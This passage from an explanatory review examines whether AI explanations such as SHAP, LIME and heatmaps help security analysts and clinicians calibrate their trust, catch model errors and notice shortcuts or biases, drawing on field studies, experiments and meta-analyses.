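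Some users did learn something about the model. One asked whether it should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in many kinds of Python programs. Explanations are supposed to reveal misleading patterns like this, but a user who spots one can't do much about the file they are reviewing, and somebody else has to repair the model. Several users wrongly expected SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

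Suh and colleagues report early impressions from demonstrations to users and project sponsors. Users said that having any explanation at all was helpful and gave them more confidence in AI. They also found it tiresome to go through the highlighted words in file after file, and wanted a summary that would interrupt their work less. Suh and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and they had not yet carried out a formal evaluation.

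### What analysts in a Norwegian study asked for

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC and showed them two alerts about a reconnaissance scan, in which an intruder probes a machine to find out which services it runs. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation listed the three most influential features and came with a summary of the training data and some help with interpretation.

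Participants found the rule-based alert easy to understand, as expected given that most of them already worked with such alerts. Unlike a feature list, a rule also lets an analyst see exactly what happened on the network and what would have prevented the alert.

The explanations from SHAP and LIME gave participants new ideas. They drew attention to details that analysts would normally have ignored, such as an unusual value in the part of a packet that identifies its protocol. One participant said this sped up the work by showing where to start. But the group as a whole saw no time advantage in either kind of alert, and thought the machine-learning alerts required more knowledge. Nobody had to make a decision during the interviews, so we can't tell whether the new ideas would have led to better decisions.

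Many participants in Eriksson and Grov's study wanted more information about the model than SHAP and LIME could provide, although the researchers had expected analysts to prefer a tool that hid such details. This seems to conflict with Sandia's finding that analysts had no interest in checking their model. The findings may differ because the Norwegian participants were being interviewed about explanations and didn't know the model, while Sandia's analysts already knew their classifier and had a queue to clear. In an interview, people may also ask for information that they would not stop to read at work.

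Some of the requests would be useful in any case. Participants wanted to know how often a rule or model had been right in the past, which is a better guide to whether an alert deserves attention than a list of features. They also asked for earlier investigations of the same type of alert, and for basic facts about the network, such as which machines were internal and what services they ran. One participant described a good alert as one "that you can act on".

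### Can analysts explain their own decisions?

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that analysts often reach the right verdict without being able to give a good reason for it. This calls into question the assumption behind AI explanations that analysts need a reason before they decide.

Twelve full-time analysts judged six real cases from their own SOC, which serves the German-speaking region of Europe. They used their usual tools, without AI, and had 30 minutes in total. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. A reason counted as correct if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would have been useful to a colleague.

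| Case | Alarm | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Correct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' ordinary network traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to a server that controls malware | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi network | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that security software had quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

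Analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83 per cent, but gave a correct reason for only 22 of those 60. (The last column in the paper adds up to 23, not 22.) Four of the six alarms were false, so somebody who called every alarm false would have scored 67 per cent, which makes the 83 per cent less impressive. The paper lists the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one.

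The gap between classifying traffic correctly and explaining why was widest for developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one could say why, and some admitted that it had just looked normal. Such intuition can be accurate when an analyst knows the network well, but it is hard to pass on to a colleague and may fail when an attacker imitates normal traffic.

Neither experience nor confidence was a reliable sign of good reasoning. One of the weakest sets of reasons came from someone with more than ten years in IT. The analysts who did best compared several fields in the logs and looked up the machines in the SOC's database. Many participants complained that information was missing, but almost everything they asked for was available, and they had not found it in the time they had.

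This suggests a modest role for AI. A tool that showed the right database entry beside the alert might have helped these analysts more than an explanation of how a model scored it. But the study did not test that, and some of the poor answers may reflect haste. Moosmann and colleagues also acknowledge that analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly.

Some analysts just repeated the name of the alert or copied the SIEM's output when they had to give a reason. If an AI supplies a fluent explanation, analysts could copy that into the report too, which would improve the written record without improving their understanding.

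### Evidence that analysts can check and reuse

In a more recent deployment, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) also logged what analysts used. They built a language-model assistant for analysts at a university's SOC, which gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the analyst's report. Most of the SOC's analysts were students, and only the more experienced analysts had access. Six of them chose to use it, on 108 tickets in about three months.

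Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It reported correct results from other security tools in text, but analysts did not want to rely on text that a language model might have made up. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the assistant attach a screenshot of each source page. After that, analysts used it on 105 tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of their final reports. In the last four weeks of the period, they used it for almost half of the SOC's tickets.

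Screenshots probably contributed to this increase, but we can't say how much. Analysts were also getting used to the assistant and writing their own instructions for it, and in July the researchers improved the layout of its reports. The researchers also worked in the SOC and were available to help, which few vendors could match.

Analysts' messages to the assistant fit the pattern from Sandia. After starting an investigation, they asked for raw evidence six times and an explanation once. They had less need to ask for explanations because the assistant's reasoning steps were already on the screen, but the paper does not report how often they read those steps.

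### Conditions for use

Where the information appears seems to matter. Sandia's analysts had to leave their main system to find the explanation, while the university's assistant put its evidence in the draft of a report that analysts already had to write. No study has tested this by showing analysts the same explanation in two places. Moving the display may not have been enough at Sandia, because logs show that most analysts who opened the program containing the explanation ignored it.

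Information also has to help with a decision the reader has to make. An analyst can close an alert after learning that the suspicious address belongs to the company's own vulnerability scanner, but not after learning that the model relies on the word "print", which helps someone who can retrain the model. In interviews at Sandia and in Norway, people asked for links to the underlying evidence and for similar past cases, and the analysts in Moosmann's study struggled to find such facts without help.

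For an explanation to be useful, analysts have to be able to check it faster than they could redo the work. They can verify a screenshot from a trusted source in seconds, but if the explanation is an obscure feature name, they have to go back to the file. Two contradictory explanations are worse still, because analysts have to investigate the explanations as well as the alert.

An organisation could test these conditions with a simple experiment. It could show the explanation beside the verdict for a random half of its alerts and leave it behind a menu for the rest, then log how long analysts keep it open and later check which decisions were right. Low use may be sensible if analysts open explanations only when the evidence is unclear, so the organisation should not aim for them to open every one. It would be more worrying if analysts skipped explanations as often on alerts the model got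 wrong as on those it got right.

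## Do explanations calibrate trust or only raise it?

An explanation may help analysts check the AI's verdict and spot errors, so that their trust rises or falls according to whether the AI deserves it. It may instead only raise their trust, because giving reasons could make any output more believable, even a wrong one.

The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the AI is wrong. Operators should follow fewer wrong outputs than they would without explanations if they use the explanations to verify, but more if the explanations persuade them. Average accuracy can't show which account is correct, because persuasion also raises accuracy when the AI is usually right.

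Explanations can calibrate trust in some analysts and only raise it in others on the same team. Suppose ten analysts each follow half of an AI's wrong outputs. After the company adds explanations, three of them check carefully and catch every mistake, while the other seven skim the explanations and follow 80 per cent of the wrong outputs. The team's over-reliance has risen from 50 to 56 per cent, even though three analysts have improved.

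### What analysts say they would accept

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about explanations. They report that participants were "consistently willing to accept" explained outputs even from a less accurate model, if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. If analysts behaved this way at work, a vendor could get them to accept a less accurate model by improving its explanations.

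But this is only what participants said they were willing to do. Neither the survey respondents nor the interviewees judged alerts whose correct answers the researchers knew, and the paper gives no survey percentage for the finding. The closest support in the interviews is one analyst's remark that 60 per cent accurate information could still save time about 60 per cent of the time. The analyst also expected to learn from experience when it would save time, which sounds more like calibration than blind acceptance.

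Rastogi and colleagues also present a "trust–explainability curve", in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed, then falls when there is too much to take in. They scored each interview remark for the trust it expressed and the complexity of the explanation it was about, then averaged the scores. The curve therefore summarises the researchers' reading of what people said and, like Rajhans's questionnaire scores, can't show whether the trust was deserved.

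The published scores don't show the fall in trust. In 20 remarks from ten analysts, trust averages 4.8 out of 10 for simple explanations, 6.5 for moderately complex ones and 8.3 for the most complex. The fall may appear in the data that Rastogi and colleagues left out for lack of space. Some of the coding is also puzzling. One remark coded as high trust in a complex explanation mostly praises clear next steps.

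CORTEX, a design based on these interviews, adjusts an explanation to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the investigation. A tier 1 analyst might see a short summary and a recommended action, while a tier 3 analyst could open the feature scores. The paper reports results for analysts who triaged ten alerts with either CORTEX or basic explanations. The average time was 3.3 minutes with CORTEX and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. Trust matched the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time with CORTEX, compared with 64 per cent with basic explanations.

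These figures aren't usable evidence that CORTEX works. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, who they were or how the researchers measured the match, and its methods section describes only the survey and interviews. Matching the model's confidence is also a poor goal if the model is overconfident.

Some interview remarks do fit the verification account, because the speakers wanted facts they could check. One analyst said that quickly seeing a known malicious domain increased their confidence considerably, and a SOC manager wanted to know what a confidence percentage was based on.

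### Explanations that raised acceptance of right and wrong answers

The best tests of the two accounts come from outside security, mostly with members of the public. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, began by noting that several earlier studies had found people decided better with explained AI advice than alone, but had used an AI that was more accurate than the people. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, even blind trust, would have improved their decisions.

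Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition after screening. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time.

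For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. For the reviews, they earned five cents for every correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy passed 90 per cent, which they could not reach by always following the AI.

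On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They reached 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, better than either the people or the AI alone. They reached 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, a difference that may be due to chance. Explanations produced no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages did not show these opposite effects, which the persuasion account predicts. They occurred even though participants had feedback and a financial reason to catch mistakes, neither of which Sandia's spam judges had.

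The exception was the book reviews, where people who saw the AI's explanation were about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations may therefore be least persuasive when operators can already recognise the AI's errors, which is also when they least need explanations.

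Readers also had little chance of detecting a mistake from the quality of the reasoning, because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in the same tone and at about the same length. A real system's argument for a wrong answer might be noticeably weaker, but operators can't rely on that.

### Forcing people to think first

If people skim explanations, making them stop and think might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals and explained its proposed replacements by their flavour and carbohydrate content.

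Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required them to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows pooled results for each group of designs.

| | No AI | Explained suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
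|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent, and since right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

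For the complete decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only slightly, and the fall may be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs clearly improved complete decisions only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants also found these designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

The experiment can't show that explanations become useful once people pay attention to them. Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, so a delay before a verdict with no explanation might have worked just as well. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so we can't credit the result to having people make their own judgement first in particular.

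### Making explanations cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is sensible to skip an explanation when checking the AI takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, and that many people will then accept the AI's answer. They think explanations in earlier experiments failed to reduce overreliance because they saved people little effort. For example, participants checking an explained answer about a passage of text still had to read the passage.

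In five experiments, 731 people used a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and over-reliance also fell when researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

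These results are the best evidence for the verification account, but mazes are an unusually favourable test of it. Checking a proposed route takes far less effort than finding one, and a route that runs into a wall is plainly wrong. Few security alerts can be checked that easily and conclusively.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalizes this limitation into a theory that an explanation of the AI's reasoning is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify its answer. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation, which would account for the many disappointing results. The theory fits the beer reviews, where highlighted words only pointed to text that participants already had to read. It also fits the spam experiment at Sandia, where participants couldn't check the listed features at all.

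### The cost of checking one alert

A simple rule captures the argument about effort. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile when

e × L > c

The tool has scored the clerk's 2:10 a.m. login and six-gigabyte transfer as suspicious. If the tool is wrong about one such alert in five, and escalating a harmless one wastes an hour of tier 2 time, then accepting its score unchecked wastes an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes per alert.

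In this version of the case, the alert is false. The IT department has moved a nightly backup to a new server, which uses the clerk's account. The decisive evidence is one line in the storage service's log showing that the files went to the company's own archive under an approved backup job. The times below are invented.

| What the analyst sees beside the verdict | Time needed to check | Average loss that checking avoids |
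|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Unfamiliar address +32; size of transfer +38 | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |
| A link to the decisive log line | 1 minute | 12 minutes |

The feature weights save a minute by showing the analyst where to start, but the analyst still has to find out whose address it is and where the files went. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves, so a busy analyst would escalate the alert without checking. The link changes that decision because it makes checking take less than the 12 minutes it saves.

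Higher stakes can also change the decision. If locking the account on payday would waste three hours, the average loss from accepting the verdict rises to 36 minutes, which makes checking worthwhile with any of the three displays. This corresponds to the maze experiment with higher pay.

The rule also applies when the tool says an alert is harmless. If it wrongly clears one alert in 1,000 and each missed theft leads to 100 hours of work, the average loss is six minutes per alert, which would justify a one-minute check but not a 14-minute one. Evidence that analysts can check quickly may therefore matter most for "harmless" verdicts, which they have the least reason to investigate from scratch.

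An explanation that makes checking easier can also make it seem unnecessary, by persuading the analyst to lower their estimate of *e* in the same rule. Suppose an impressive chart convinces the analyst that the tool is wrong only once in 100 alerts of this kind. The expected benefit of checking then appears to fall from 12 minutes to 36 seconds, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

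The tool selects which line a link shows, so if it retrieves only evidence that supports its verdict, a quick check will make its wrong verdicts look right. Many alerts also have no decisive line. A thief who logged in with the clerk's password and copied files the clerk often uses might leave the same records as a clerk working late, and only a phone call would settle the matter.

### What the meta-analyses add

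The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on explanations would provide, because studies with and without explanations may differ in many other ways. Still, if explanations usually helped people a lot, the effect would probably have shown up across so many experiments.

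The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. Combining them produced better results than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to ignore advice. In a bird classification task, people who scored 81 per cent alone reached 90 per cent with the help of an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. In a task to spot fake hotel reviews, people who scored 55 per cent alone reached 69 per cent with an equally accurate AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

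The same researchers have since found a more favourable result for explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

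That association doesn't favour verification over persuasion. In decision tasks, the AI was on average better than the people, so explanations that only persuaded people to follow it would also have improved their results compared with working alone. Support for verification would require an association between explanations and better results relative to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and the paper reports no such association.

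Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also acknowledge that their agents may have missed studies or misread designs. A second AI agent agreed with 83 per cent of a sample of 30 decisions about which papers to include. The disagreements arose when it couldn't open the full text.

In another of their comparisons, paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, so the Mechanical Turk experiments with beer reviews and meals may understate what professionals could gain. However, the fraud analysts who gained nothing measurable from explanations were professionals.

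### Making analysts judge first

A SOC could hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. The meal experiment suggests that this kind of measure would reduce over-reliance, but it could take too much time. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62 per cent. A 30-second wait on each of the remaining 1,456 would take analysts about 12 hours a day. A proper first judgement would usually take longer than 30 seconds, and could use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

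Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice could also increase under-reliance. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who had already given an answer usually didn't switch to the AI's, even when it was right. An analyst who has just dismissed an alert may also resist a correct warning from the AI.

An analyst's first judgement is not fully independent if the AI has already sorted the queue. An analyst who knows that the most suspicious alerts come first can infer from an alert's position how suspicious the AI rated it. To get an independent judgement, the SOC would have to mix in some alerts at random.

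Recording first judgements lets a SOC use its own alerts to measure how much analysts rely on the tool. But as von Felten and colleagues point out, only cases where analyst and tool initially disagree are informative. A team that usually agrees with its tool would therefore need many alerts to learn much.

### Showing evidence for both answers

Another way to make an explanation less persuasive is to show evidence both for and against the AI's verdict. For the clerk's alert, the screen might list the unfamiliar address and the large transfer on one side and the approved backup job on the other. ContextBuddy uses a similar layout, but its user study didn't test this idea because every participant saw both sides.

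Bansal and colleagues tested two-sided explanations, which highlighted the words supporting each of the AI's two most likely answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, these increased over-reliance less than one-sided highlights did, but they also helped less when the AI was right. In the main experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation on any task. Participants were also less likely to call two-sided explanations useful.

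They then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. For the beer reviews, this meant the 25 where its confidence was below 89.2 per cent. People agreed with the AI less often on uncertain cases, as hoped, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

A likely reason is that the AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews. If people had overridden it on five of them at random, they would on average have rejected 3.6 right answers and 1.4 wrong ones. Doubting the AI helps only if people can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. In a SOC, showing innocent explanations indiscriminately could lead analysts to dismiss real attacks, since nearly every attack has some feature that looks normal.

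### Confidence scores and the cost of errors

An analyst can read a confidence score in almost no time and, if the score is calibrated, see how often similar outputs are right. Among outputs with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be correct. Bansal and colleagues calibrated the AI's confidence scores for reviews in their experiment, and seven of its eight mistakes on the beer reviews were in the lower-confidence half.

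It isn't clear how much the score itself helped, because nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answer without it. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with and without a confidence figure. A SOC would also have to keep adjusting its scores as attackers and ordinary network activity change, or the scores would gradually mislead analysts.

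What an analyst should do depends on how bad each kind of error would be, so even an accurate probability isn't enough to decide. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing calibrated confidence, a label for uncertain cases and a recommendation based on a probability threshold that reflects how bad each error is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, their threshold is about 9 per cent.

They tested this in a simulation without people, applying fixed rules to records from a public intrusion dataset. They ran the rules with two models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees).

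| Rule for escalating an alert | Logistic regression: attacks missed | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: attacks missed | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Unadjusted score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of at least 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The 70 per cent rule represents analysts who see unadjusted confidence scores and escalate only when the score is high. Chowdhury and Tanvir chose that rule themselves, so the extra missed attacks follow from their assumption and aren't evidence that such a display misleads anyone. Their planned study of 25 students and 15 practitioners could test the assumption.

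The simulation does show how much a threshold can matter. Lowering it to 9 per cent prevented most of the missed attacks, but increased false alarms by 57 per cent with logistic regression and 50 per cent with the random forest. The uncertainty label contributed nothing to this result, because it escalates alerts with scores between 45 and 55 per cent, which are all already above the 9 per cent threshold.

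Attacks are also far more common in this dataset than in a real queue. In the earlier example with one attack in 10,000 alerts, only about one flag in 100 was right, so an operator following the 9 per cent rule would dismiss a typical flag. Escalating such flags makes sense only if a missed attack does at least 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Confidence scores could also help a SOC choose which alerts need a forced first judgement. If the scores separated the AI's mistakes from its correct answers as well as the beer-review scores did, requiring a first judgement on only the less confident half of alerts would cover seven in eight mistakes and take half the time. None of these experiments tested that combination, and it would miss attacks that the AI labels harmless with high confidence, such as those by an intruder who has learned to imitate ordinary traffic.

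## Do explanations reduce the influence of a biased model?

In the experiments so far, explanations have done little to reduce a biased model's influence on people, and in one experiment they increased it. The participants were clinicians and members of the public, not security operators.

A biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, so an operator who spots the pattern could avoid many errors. For an explanation to help with this, it must reveal the bias, and the operator must recognise it as a bias and correct for it in the right direction.

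Suppose most of the thefts in a company's training records came through one VPN provider (a service that relays its users' traffic), and the model learned to treat that provider as a sign of theft. The company's Singapore office has since started using the same provider. A SHAP chart that lists "VPN provider +30" reveals the pattern, but an analyst will recognise it as a bias only if they know that the Singapore office uses this provider. They should then ignore those 30 points and judge the alert on the remaining evidence, because dismissing every alert from Singapore would also be a bias.

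Failures at each step compound, so if each of the three steps succeeded six times in ten, explanations would correct only about one biased output in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22).

### Shortcuts in network-security models

Researchers use the term "shortcuts" for misleading patterns in training data, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. High accuracy on test data doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same pattern. Security models may be especially prone to shortcuts because public datasets are scarce and many come from artificial traffic or small test networks.

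*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool for finding such problems. Trustee takes a trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that imitates the model. The tree must match the model's outputs closely but stay small enough for an expert to read. Trustee builds several candidate trees and keeps the one that agrees best with the others, which makes a misleading tree less likely.

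Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were public. They report that some models relied on shortcuts or other spurious correlations, and that some failed on data unlike their training data. They consider LIME and SHAP unsuitable for finding such problems because those methods explain one decision at a time, so the conclusion depends on which decisions someone examines. For example, a chart for one alert might show that a feature added 30 points, while a tree that tests this feature first shows that every decision involves that test.

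After an explanation reveals a suspicious feature, someone still has to investigate why the model relies on it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee on four models that separated attacks from harmless traffic. The top of the tree was identical for all four, and it pointed to "time to live", a number in each packet that falls by one at every router. The researchers then examined the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the harmless traffic came from. Its layout was so flat that nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same value, so the models could recognise that traffic by how far it had travelled.

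The next set of models relied on what seemed to be another shortcut, a feature describing how much data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. The researchers changed how they collected data to remove it. LIME and SHAP had pointed to the same features as Trustee, but the researchers called that evidence "necessary but not sufficient" to show that the models had learned a shortcut.

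A SOC analyst would have struggled to reach the same conclusion from an alert. Time to live can look like a sensible feature because an odd value may indicate forged traffic. To recognize it as a shortcut, the analyst would have had to know where the training data came from, and to fix it, they would have needed new data. Trustee is therefore evidence that explanations can help developers inspect a model, which fits the greater interest Sandia's model maintainers showed in explanations.

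Even developers can't use Trustee to certify a model. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a model may be unsound even if developers find no shortcuts, although a single shortcut is enough to show that it is untrustworthy. Researchers are still developing ways to search for shortcuts in network data. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) presents one for models that classify encrypted traffic, and describes earlier work in which researchers combined explanations with their knowledge of the subject to identify spurious features.

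### Shortcuts that nobody has warned about

That reliance on prior knowledge is a serious limitation, because people need explanations most when they don't already know what is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a shortcut in the training images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children's hands, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to new images and checked that the model changed its answer at least 85 per cent of the time.

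The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlighted the parts of the image that mattered most to the model's answer. Concept scores measured how much the model depended on a concept the user had chosen, such as "hospital tag". The third kind listed the training images that had most influenced the answer.

Feature attributions highlighted the hospital tag when a model relied on it and the image contained one. But they also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model had ignored it, so a developer could reject a good model because of a false alarm. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background. These were attribution methods for images, not SHAP or LIME, and false alarms may be more or less common with security alert features.

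If the images contained no tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues compared a flawed model's explanations with a sound model's on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The explanations therefore differed, but somebody with only one model could not make this comparison, and seeing the difference would not lead them to look for a tag.

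*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can expose an unknown shortcut, and argues that some explanations may do so. This would help reveal the bias, but it would not show that a person reading the explanation would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some heard in advance about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

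| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept scores led people to reject a flawed model, and only when people had a warning. Even without a warning, though, feature attributions and concept scores seem to have raised some doubt. People who saw them gave the flawed model a 3 and the sound model a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. But a 3 is a neutral answer, and a company keen to launch its product might well go ahead.

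Participants were also judging a whole model, as a developer would. An operator has a harder task, because they see a single output and have a queue to clear.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

The closest test of professionals judging individual cases is a medical study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each participant read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

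Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with every AI prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians judged the first two patients without AI and were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions for six patients, some from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For a biased model, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as an elderly patient's less dense bones.

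| Change in accuracy from 73% | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by about a fifth less when they saw heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant. With the sound model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heatmaps than without. Even if both differences are real, the heatmaps helped about as much with the sound model as with the biased one. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model.

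Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was wrong. The heatmaps did show that the model was using the wrong part of the image, so the failure occurred when clinicians interpreted or acted on them. Accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians overlooked the problem or noticed it and followed the model anyway. Clinicians also had to infer what the heatmaps meant, because a highlighted bone does not directly show that the model is using the patient's age.

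The biased model mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly cleared. In security terms, it led them to raise more false alarms. In the phishing and spam experiments, false all-clears were the clearer problem. A biased model can probably cause either error, depending on the direction of its bias.

#### What carries over to security

A strength of this experiment is that it compared the same predictions with and without explanations in a large group of professionals, which most of the SOC experiments did not do. It shows that expertise and a visible warning sign may not be enough to protect people from a systematic error, and there is no obvious reason to assume that security teams are an exception.

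The effect is probably a different size for security analysts. The clinicians saw only a few biased predictions in a survey, whereas analysts use a tool for months and may learn how it tends to behave. A label such as "VPN provider" is also easier to interpret than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But clinicians know what a chest X-ray should show, while Sandia's analysts had to interpret feature names that meant little to anyone outside the development team.

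A SOC could run a similar experiment by planting a known shortcut in a test copy of its model and showing explanations with a random half of the alerts. If explanations reduced the influence of the bias, analysts would override more of the errors caused by the shortcut when they saw explanations, but no more of the correct outputs. Warning only half of the analysts that the model may contain a shortcut would show whether the others could find it without a warning.

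### When an explanation shows gender, or a stand-in for it

A model may also treat groups of people unequally. A feature attribution can reveal this directly if the model uses a protected feature, such as gender. More often the model uses a proxy, a feature that is correlated with the protected one, and the explanation lists only the proxy.

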